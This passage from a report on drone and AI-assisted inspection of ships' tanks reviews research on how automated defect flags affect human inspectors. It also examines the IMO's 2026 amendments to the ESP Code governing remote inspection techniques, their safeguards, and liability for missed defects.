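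Experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists categorised 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

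This compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping. Still, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Advice may influence people more when they choose between neighbouring categories than when they decide whether a bulge exists. If so, software that proposes a grade for coating or corrosion could sway an experienced surveyor more than software that marks a possible crack.

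### When inspectors dismiss correct flags

People can also dismiss defects that the software has correctly flagged. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 airport screeners using aids of varying reliability. When the software gave a false alarm on 20% of harmless images and only 30% of its alarms were right, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets, a response researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

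The drone's detector has a lower false-alarm rate, but only 27% of its flags are correct. The software missed two defects. A surveyor who dismissed two of the 18 correct flags would miss another two, and one who dismissed half of them would miss another nine.

Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are right. The 2022 and 2025 studies go further and recommend a second search of every bag that the software flags. The 2025 study adds that screeners should still inspect the images themselves, because the software misses some bombs and doesn't look for guns or knives.

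On a ship, a similar rule could prevent the surveyor from dismissing a possible crack from the flagged picture alone. Someone would first have to film the spot from another angle, clean it or test it. Doing this for 49 false flags could take a long time, so a classification society might limit the rule to places where a crack would be serious.

Reducing false alarms would also help, but that depends on the data as well as the software. Tunukovic et al. (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, examine how people and machine learning could share the analysis of scans of carbon-fibre aircraft parts. They report that people still do most of this analysis by hand or with simple rules, such as flagging every signal above a set strength, and that these rules are often unreliable when the data is noisy.

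### Do explanations make flags more useful?

A flag is easier to check if it shows what the software reacted to. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged almost 14 years of experience. Each judged pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a good board for comparison. Software gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. About half of the workers, assigned at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the suspicious areas.

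They repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Circuit boards: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Chest X-rays: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Chest X-rays: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

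The heatmap helped the factory workers considerably. Those with only a score found fewer defects than the software did alone, because they rejected some of its correct warnings. Those with the heatmap followed correct predictions more often and overruled more of the wrong ones. Both groups took about five seconds per picture, so the heatmap didn't slow them down.

The radiologists also followed correct predictions more often with a heatmap, and they were better at recognising healthy X-rays. But they found no more lesions and overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions. According to its published scores, the software was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, compared with five of the 200 circuit boards. In each experiment, two of the errors were missed defects and three were false alarms. Five errors per experiment are too few to show much about which kinds of mistake a heatmap helps people to catch.

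The radiologists still used their own judgement. They found 90.4% of the lesions and the software found 71.4%, so they must have found at least 66% of those it missed. They seem to have had more trouble rejecting its false alarms. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious because a missed lesion is more serious than a false alarm, which is also true of cracks on ships.

The difference between the tasks may explain why the heatmap was more useful in the factory. A factory worker can see at once whether a component is present in the highlighted place, but a radiologist still has to decide what a highlighted faint shadow on an X-ray means. A possible crack beside a weld is more like the shadow, and a surveyor has no picture of how that piece of rusty steel should look.

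Neither experiment had a group without software, so the results can't show whether the workers or radiologists would have done better alone. Defects also appeared in 14% of the images, a higher share than in their normal work. Even if a heatmap helped surveyors judge the software's flags, they might still overlook defects in images where the software highlighted nothing.

### Who should look first?

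The table below shows how many of the detector's two missed defects would remain undetected, on average, under several ways an inspection team can arrange the work. It excludes defects that the software flags but the surveyor wrongly dismisses. The surveyor's detection rates of 80% and 30% are invented.

| Order of work | Images the surveyor reads | Missed defects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images only | 67 | 2 |
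| Machine first: the surveyor reads everything with the flags visible and finds 30% of the unflagged defects | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Person first: the surveyor reads everything, finds 80%, then sees the flags and keeps every finding | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Independent double reading: the surveyor finds 80% without seeing the flags, and someone else compares the results | 1,000 | 0.4 |

At ten seconds an image, the surveyor would need about 11 minutes to review the 67 flagged images and nearly three hours to review all 1,000. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. With similar breaks, reviewing all the images would take more than four hours. But a surveyor who looks only at flagged images can't find the two defects the detector missed.

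When the machine goes first, the surveyor reads 15 times as many images as when reading only the flagged ones, but finds on average only 0.6 of the two defects the machine missed. This figure rests on the pessimistic assumption that the surveyor finds 30% of unflagged defects. If the flags reduced detection in the same proportion as the aid did for the students in the flight simulator, the surveyor would find about 49% of unflagged defects and would still miss about one of the two.

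Showing inspectors the system's flags may lower detection, but it may also reduce false alarms and shorten the search. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced the share of cancers that radiologists found by 7% and increased the share of healthy cases they cleared by 28%. The average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The radiologists may have wanted more evidence before raising an alarm, or they may have missed cancers because they searched for less time. Cancers were far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

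Having the surveyor inspect before seeing the software's flags prevents the flags from influencing the initial search. Josten lists *anchoring*, relying too heavily on the first piece of information, among the biases that affect people who work with automation. A surveyor who writes down a finding first at least has their own judgement to compare with the software's.

The software can still influence surveyors after they have made their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed a mammogram's category, they sometimes said that the output had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI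 was the main reason.

A surveyor might withdraw a correct finding because the software hadn't flagged it. If the surveyor withdrew a quarter of their correct but unflagged findings, 0.8 defects would remain missed instead of 0.4. The team could prevent some of these withdrawals by keeping the surveyor's first answers on record and requiring a new picture or test before anyone deletes a finding.

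Independent double reading provides more protection, but someone has to compare the results and investigate disagreements. The surveyor will also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 2% of the 931 defect-free images that the software passed, the team would have another 19 places to check.

The second reader could also be a person. In two experiments, Bertović tested whether trainees tried less hard when someone else shared responsibility for the result. Those who expected another inspector to check their work tried as hard as when they worked alone. Those who checked someone else's results generally improved on them, even when they believed the previous inspector was very experienced. But those results contained 13 errors, four more than Bertović had intended, so the trainees could easily see that the work needed checking. They might have been less careful if the previous inspector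 had been reliable.

Bertović still recommends that the second inspector not know the first one's results, because earlier research had found that people sometimes make less effort when others share a task. But a surveyor who sees the software's flags knows all of its results. In a 1986 survey she cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything that another inspector had missed, so inspectors may not search very hard even in a formal second check.

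A surveyor who doesn't have time to read every image without the automated flags could do so only for images of high-risk places. For 200 images, this would take about half an hour.

### Are Bureau Veritas's two stages independent?

At Bureau Veritas, AI analyses drone images before the surveyor validates the findings. Alex Gregg-Smith, president of the company's marine and offshore division, calls this a "two-stage quality-assurance process" in a Bureau Veritas press release.

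If validating means checking only what the software flagged, the second stage can remove false flags but can't recover missed defects. A surveyor who also reads the other images may find some of those defects, depending on how much the flags affect the search. The press release doesn't specify which images the surveyor reads and gives no detection rates for either stage.

Two stages are fully independent only if the chance that both miss a defect equals the software's chance of missing it multiplied by the surveyor's. In the example, this is 10% × 20% = 2%, or 0.4 of the 20 defects.

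The stages can fail this test even if the surveyor never sees the flags. Suppose 15 of the defects are easy to see and five are hard. The software finds all the easy ones and three of the hard ones. The surveyor finds 14 of the easy and two of the hard, which is still 80% overall. Because both of the software's misses are hard to see, the surveyor has only a 40% chance of finding each, and 1.2 defects remain on average. That is nearly as many as when the flags reduced the surveyor's detection to 30%.

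Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Testers could give the same images to two groups of surveyors, one with the software's flags and one without. If the flags do not influence surveyors, both groups should find the same share of the defects the software missed. Testers could then look only at the group without flags to find out whether people and software have the same weaknesses. If those surveyors found the defects the software missed as often as those it caught, shared weaknesses would be unlikely to matter much. Testers would need to establish the true condition of the steel beforehand, without relying on the same images.

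The test would need many defects that the software missed. At two per 1,000 images, collecting 50 would take 25,000 images. Testers could instead hide the flags on some defects that the software had found. This would show whether surveyors overlook unflagged defects, but not whether they tend to miss the same defects as the software, because the software can detect all of these.

Airports can test baggage screeners during real work through *threat image projection*, in which a computer adds stored pictures of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes its use to measure screeners' performance and give them frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. The method also makes targets more common, which may counteract the tendency to miss rare ones.

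A classification society could insert unflagged pictures of known cracks among a surveyor's images and reveal them after the surveyor had answered. It would have to keep these pictures out of the ship's report. They would also have to match the tank's coating, lighting and structure, since a surveyor who recognised them as tests would probably search them more carefully than the other images.

Bureau Veritas's surveyors can already form an independent opinion, because they can watch the live video before the software analyses it. Writing down suspected defects during the flight would preserve that opinion, although a surveyor who is also handling the drone would search less thoroughly than in a full review of the video afterwards.

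The effects could change over months or years, which experiments lasting an hour or two can't show. Josten warns that complacency around automation can erode people's skills. Surveyors who mostly confirm or reject flags would get less practice at finding defects themselves, so a test of their independence would need to be repeated over time.

### Judging steel through a camera

A surveyor and software that read the same pictures independently can find only the defects visible in them. Suppose the tank contains five cracks in addition to the 20 defects in the example, all either under mud or too tightly closed to appear on camera. Independent double reading would then miss an average of 5.4 defects rather than 0.4.

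A surveyor within reach of the steel can wipe away mud, feel whether a coating has blistered, or tap a plate to check for loose scale. These checks provide evidence that the video doesn't, so they can expose errors that both the software and a person watching the video would make.

Video also limits the choice of viewpoint. In a tank, a surveyor can hold the lamp at a low angle to see whether a dark line is a crack, a scratch or a shadow. On live video, they can ask for another angle, but the drone may not fit behind a bracket. If the software flags a possible crack after the crew has closed the tank, the surveyor may have to judge it from the same image the software analysed. Running the analysis before the drone leaves the tank would allow a second look.

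The camera has advantages too. A surveyor can enlarge a picture, compare it with one from the last survey or ask a colleague for an independent opinion. Surveyors can also examine high structure without standing on a ladder, which may help those who are uncomfortable at heights.

Losing touch and sound probably matters most where the picture is ambiguous or dirt hides the surface. If a technician has to enter the tank anyway to measure thickness, they could also clean the doubtful welds and tap the surrounding plates, including some places the software didn't flag.

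## What do maritime rules require of the surveyor and the robot?

From 2028, international rules will require surveyors of bulk carriers and oil tankers to check a robot's results at places they choose. The requirement is part of amendments to the 2011 ESP Code, the IMO's mandatory rules for enhanced surveys of these ships. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the amendments on 21 May 2026 and approved accompanying guidelines on remote inspection techniques (RIT) at the same meeting.

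### How the IMO arrived at the rules

The final text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) and is due to take effect on 1 January 2028. Governments can still stop it if more than a third of the parties to SOLAS (the main treaty on safety at sea), or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object before 1 July 2027. That looks unlikely, since nobody submitted comments on the draft, according to the report's main volume.

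The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) made the proposal. An early version, *Use of remote inspection techniques*, proposed allowing remote inspection techniques (RIT) as an alternative to a close-up survey. IACS had dropped that aim by the time it wrote *Allowing the use of remote inspection techniques* (2024), which describes RIT as support for surveyors. The adopted Code likewise lets a surveyor use RIT "to assist the close-up survey".

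In practice, this change mainly affects what the surveyor must do after the robot's inspection. If a bracket is ten metres up and no ladder reaches it, the surveyor may still see it only on a screen, because the robot has replaced the staging. But if the video shows damage that the surveyor thinks needs attention, the Code requires a traditional survey without RIT. The surveyor must also confirm some of the other results.

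IACS wanted the Code to refer to its own Recommendation 42, which gives guidelines on RIT. Its early proposal also drew on Unified Requirement Z17, whose section 13 covers outside firms that carry out surveys using RIT. The adopted Code instead refers to the IMO's guidelines and has its own procedure for certifying firms, so governments rather than IACS now control the text.

The guidelines are non-mandatory, according to the *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the Liberian ship registry. The Code still requires people to take them into account when validating equipment or writing a firm's procedures. When the guidelines were in draft, one country's delegation worried that their frequent use of "should" might lead people to read the Code's mandatory rules less strictly. Lloyd's Register's *SDC 11 summary report* adds that the guidelines could be applied to other types of ship.

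Until 2028, much depends on the flag state. *SC No. 13 of 2018*, a circular from Singapore's port authority (MPA), already accepts RIT under certain conditions. Under the circular, a surveyor "may" confirm the results at selected places, if required, but the amended Code makes this confirmation a duty.

### Where a robot may go

The Code allows RIT in a close-up survey only where the ship's permanent ladders and walkways don't give access. It also rules out:

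- ballast tanks and other spaces whose required hard coating is in less than GOOD condition, the Code's top grade;
- ballast tanks with a soft or semi-hard coating, or without a hard coating from the time of construction;
- areas with a recorded history of significant corrosion, cracks or buckling.

These limits keep robots away from the steel where a missed defect is most likely to matter. A surveyor can't use a drone to examine a bracket that has cracked repeatedly, however good the drone's camera is. But the limits depend on earlier surveys and visual judgements. If earlier surveyors missed the cracks in a bracket, it has no recorded history of cracking, and a surveyor may use a drone to examine it. If two surveyors graded the same coating differently, as the American bridge inspectors often did with whole structures, they would also disagree about whether the drone may enter the tank.

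Robots will mostly examine well-kept steel, so they will find few defects. Hundreds of clean surveys in well-coated tanks would be weak evidence that the same drone could find cracks in an old, rusty one. Most alarms from any defect-flagging software would also be false in well-coated tanks, as in the earlier example of a nearly new ship.

Drones may also improve safety less than their supporters expect. The Code requires the same cleaning whether or not the surveyor uses RIT, including the removal of loose scale, dirt, water and oil residues. Cleaning makes the pictures more useful, since mud and loose rust hide cracks. But unless a machine does the cleaning, people still have to enter the tank before the drone does, even though the drone spares the surveyor a climb.

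### Who decides for older ships?

Once a ship has had its third renewal survey (the Code's name for the five-yearly special survey), at about 15 years old, RIT needs the agreement of the flag state, which may add requirements or limits. The IMO expressly reserved this decision for the government itself, although a classification society acting for the flag state can generally give such approvals elsewhere in the Code.

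The attending surveyor therefore can't permit RIT on an older ship, but can still decline to use it, because under the Code the surveyor "may" use it but doesn't have to. There is a good case for this arrangement, because a surveyor who has to decide on the day, with the yard waiting, is under more pressure to agree than an official in an office. The shipowner is also a client of the surveyor's society. But the official hasn't seen the tank, and flag states may set quite different conditions, which matters because an owner can choose where to register a ship.

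The new rules may make it easier to get approval for robots on younger ships. In 2025, Bureau Veritas told owners that the flag state had to confirm the use of a robot on any ship in the enhanced programme. Under the amended Code, a classification society authorised by the flag state could approve a robot's use on its own until the ship's third renewal survey.

### What the safeguards test

Most of the Code's safeguards apply to the equipment or the firm that operates it. The table shows what each safeguard mainly covers and what could still go wrong.

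| Safeguard | Mainly bears on | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The attending surveyor continuously directs and controls the work | Autonomy | Whether the surveyor notices a problem |
| The survey programme and planning meeting cover the technique's limits | Knowledge | Whether the surveyor acts on them |
| The team validates the equipment on board before each survey | Equipment | Whether the surveyor finds the defects in its pictures |
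| The firm passes an audit and a demonstration | The firm and its equipment | How many defects surveyors miss when they use it |
| The firm trains its operators | The operators' knowledge | The surveyor's knowledge of the robot |
| The surveyor re-examines serious damage without RIT | Trust in reported defects | Missed defects |
| The surveyor confirms results at selected places | Trust in all results, including clean ones | Every other place |

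**Presence and control.** The Code sets no level of autonomy. It defines RIT as any means of surveying structure without direct physical access by the surveyor. *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026), from the Norwegian classification society DNV, includes divers and climbers among the examples. The rules therefore concern the surveyor's physical access to the structure, and they apply to a climber with a camera as well as to a drone.

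The phrase "continuous direction and control" still limits autonomy indirectly. A drone that follows a mapped route would probably qualify if the surveyor watches live and can stop or redirect it. A crawler that inspects the hull on its own between surveys and delivers its data later probably would not. Even with a live feed, a surveyor who is formally in control can lose attention and fail to notice that the drone skipped a bay.

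Read literally, this clause and the certification rules apply only when an outside firm does the work. A classification society acting for the flag state counts as the "Administration", which may carry out RIT itself. The rules on certified operators would then not cover Bureau Veritas's own drone surveyors, although one of them both flies the drone and searches for defects. Bureau Veritas may well train them to a higher standard, but the Code's certification procedure doesn't require it to.

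The owner has to include RIT in the survey programme, along with its limits, the areas it will cover and the method for measuring the steel's thickness at the same time. The planning meeting before the survey must cover these points and the confirmatory checks, which gives the surveyor a chance to learn where the robot is weak. However, the Code doesn't specify how precisely the limits must be described. "Reduced performance in poor light" would count as a limit, but would hardly help a surveyor decide which brackets to re-examine.

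Before every survey on board, the team must validate the equipment in that day's light, humidity and dust. IACS's *Amendments to the 2011 ESP Code* (2025), an October report on the draft guidelines, describes a proposed verification card for checking image resolution, detail, contrast and colour from several viewing directions. The drafting group recommended more tests with real equipment to find out whether the card's criteria were suitable. The draft allowed other methods, but one delegation wanted to make the card compulsory so that results from different firms would be comparable. LISCR lists pre-inspection verification among the contents of the approved guidelines.

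A check like this can reveal a dirty lens or a badly placed lamp, which a certificate issued ashore can't. It doesn't test whether the surveyor would find a crack during an inspection, because people looking at a card already know where the pattern is. A surveyor may have to notice a faint line in an unexpected place after an hour of looking at sound steel. To test that, the team could put samples with known cracks along the route and record how many the surveyor finds.

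For a firm to be approved, its supervisor needs two years' experience inspecting ships' structures, and its operators need a year as an assistant, with at least five assignments. Operators must also learn the names and layout of ship structure and how to recognise corrosion, buckling, cracks and failed coating. This training should reduce a problem seen in the Genoa trials, where pilots often lacked the vocabulary.

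The certification annex contains no matching course for surveyors on how the robot works or fails. The IMO told the drafting group to include surveyors' training in the guidelines, but the guidelines aren't binding.

To be certified, the firm has to demonstrate a close-up survey, either on a ship or in a test environment. The annex doesn't specify how many defects the demonstration should include or what share of them the team must find. A firm could therefore pass by producing clear pictures and a tidy report. Once certified, the firm must renew its certificate at least every three years and immediately report any change to its certified operation. A routine update to a drone's navigation software can alter where the drone goes wrong, so whether such an update counts as a change could become important.

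The October 2025 draft would have put the results of tests ashore and on board into a "Statement of Capability", a formal record of a system's capabilities and limits. Its six goals were fitness for purpose, safety, efficiency, accurate data, secure storage and, for systems that measure thickness, results as good as manual ones. All six describe the system. The draft left the test methods to flag states, classification societies and laboratories, so two drones with similar statements might have passed quite different tests.

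LISCR describes the approved guidelines as covering the certification of systems as well as firms. The nearest equivalent in the binding Code is the firm's certificate, which must state any restrictions on its services and equipment. Neither certificate has to report how many cracks surveyors found in the system's pictures, the figure a surveyor would most need to judge a result showing no cracks.

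Confirmatory surveys, which are checks at selected places, are the only safeguard that tests the combined work of the robot, the operator and the surveyor. The Code calls these checks random but also lets the surveyor select the places, and it sets no minimum number.

Random checks alone would rarely expose a bad system. Suppose one place in a hundred has a defect and the robot's pictures reveal none of them. Even a surveyor who never missed a defect would have a 90% chance of finding none in ten random places examined by hand (0.99 to the power of 10). The surveyor might take this as proof that the robot works. As with images that software leaves unmarked, the surveyor would do better to concentrate on places where cracks are likely and add a few random checks in case those expectations are wrong.

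LISCR says all these measures aim to provide at least as much assurance as a conventional survey. Nobody has established how much that is, because so few measurements exist of how many defects surveyors find when inspecting from within arm's reach. A flag state can check that a firm followed the procedure, but it has no agreed detection rate to compare the result with.

### Image resolution and artificial intelligence

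The drafting group, which included representatives of 14 countries, disagreed about the required image resolution. Its members considered 1280 × 720, 1920 × 1080 and 3840 × 2160 pixels, and slightly preferred the lowest after weighing performance, practicality and market availability. The adopted Code requires a live high-definition feed and a high-definition screen but doesn't specify a resolution in pixels, and neither does LISCR's summary of the guidelines.

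A minimum number of pixels would not by itself ensure enough detail, because the camera's distance from the steel matters as much. If a picture covers a one-metre width of plating, each pixel covers 0.78 mm at the lowest of the three resolutions, 0.52 mm at the middle one and 0.26 mm at the highest. Moving the lowest-resolution camera closer, so that the picture covers half a metre, reduces this to 0.39 mm, which is finer than the middle resolution achieves from further away. Even then, a tightly closed crack may be much narrower than a pixel. A rule specifying the smallest detail that must be visible on the steel would account for both distance and resolution, and an on-site check could test it.

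The group was also divided on AI that recognises defects. It had written the draft assuming that live video is enough for a surveyor to carry out a close-up survey. It treated image recognition and laser-scanned 3D models as possible additions, and asked its parent sub-committee to decide whether and how to include them. Neither the adopted rules for bulk carriers nor LISCR's summary of the guidelines mentions AI. The rules don't approve it as a substitute for the surveyor's search, but they also don't forbid a surveyor to use it as an extra source of information.

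This leaves the order of work open. Software could analyse the recording after the surveyor has noted any defects, or mark possible defects on the live video during the search. Both seem compatible with the Code, but evidence from other kinds of inspection suggests that surveyors could miss more defects under one than the other.

Surveyors must follow up damage without RIT, which could also affect how they treat the flags. Accepting a flag as serious may mean building staging and delaying the ship. If most flags are false, a surveyor has a strong reason to dismiss doubtful ones after looking only at the picture.

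### Surveys with nobody on board

The IMO deals with remote surveys separately. DNV's *IMO III 11* reports that an IMO sub-committee finalised guidance on remote surveys, audits and security checks, and the Maritime Safety Committee approved it as a circular in May 2026.

In July 2026, the sub-committee agreed on a system of codes for which survey items are eligible for remote survey, according to ABS's *III 12 Brief* (2026). The codes belong to the guidelines for the Harmonized System of Survey and Certification, which coordinates the surveys a ship needs for its certificates. Sorting by item makes sense because the surveyor's absence matters much more for some items than for others. A surveyor ashore can read a document as well as one on board, but can't tap a plate.

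An owner can't get round the ESP Code by combining the two methods, for example by having a firm fly a drone through a tank while the surveyor watches from another country. LISCR notes that the RIT rules assume a surveyor on board. Without one, nobody could carry out the confirmatory checks or examine damage first-hand, which are the safeguards that don't depend on the video.

### Who answers for a missed defect?

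The Code assigns tasks to the people involved but doesn't settle who pays if a ship is lost. IACS's *Amendments to the 2011 ESP Code* (2024) reports that a clause on legal liability was proposed during drafting but did not gain support. Compensation will therefore depend largely on contracts and national law.

Suppose a crack appears at the edge of the video for two seconds, nobody notices it and the report lists the bracket as sound. The *surveyor* directed the flight, and the report has to show that the surveyor reviewed and approved it. Professionally, the surveyor would be the first to have to explain the miss. The *classification society* employs the surveyor and may also have approved the survey programme, certified the firm and issued the ship's certificate. It would have to say whether it gave the surveyor enough time and training.

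The *service firm* is responsible for its operators, equipment and report. It can lose its certification if it uses RIT improperly, reports the results improperly or fails to disclose a change. An honest failure to spot a defect in good video might not count as any of these. The *maker* has few direct duties under the certification procedure, which covers its product mainly through the firm. If a faulty position estimate had made the drone skip the bracket, the firm or the owner might have a claim against the maker, but they would first have to show that the fault existed.

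A RIT report must include all videos and images, the areas covered, the location and size of any damage, and the equipment and operators used. After a casualty caused by a crack, investigators could search the video for it, which they can't do when a surveyor has inspected the tank with a torch. The video could clear the surveyor if the crack isn't visible, but it could also make the surveyor look careless, because a faint line is much easier to see once people know where the ship broke.

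If the drone skips a bay, there is no such picture. An error in the drone's position estimate could lead the firm to report the bay as covered, and the surveyor might approve the report in good faith and later be held responsible for the missed bay.
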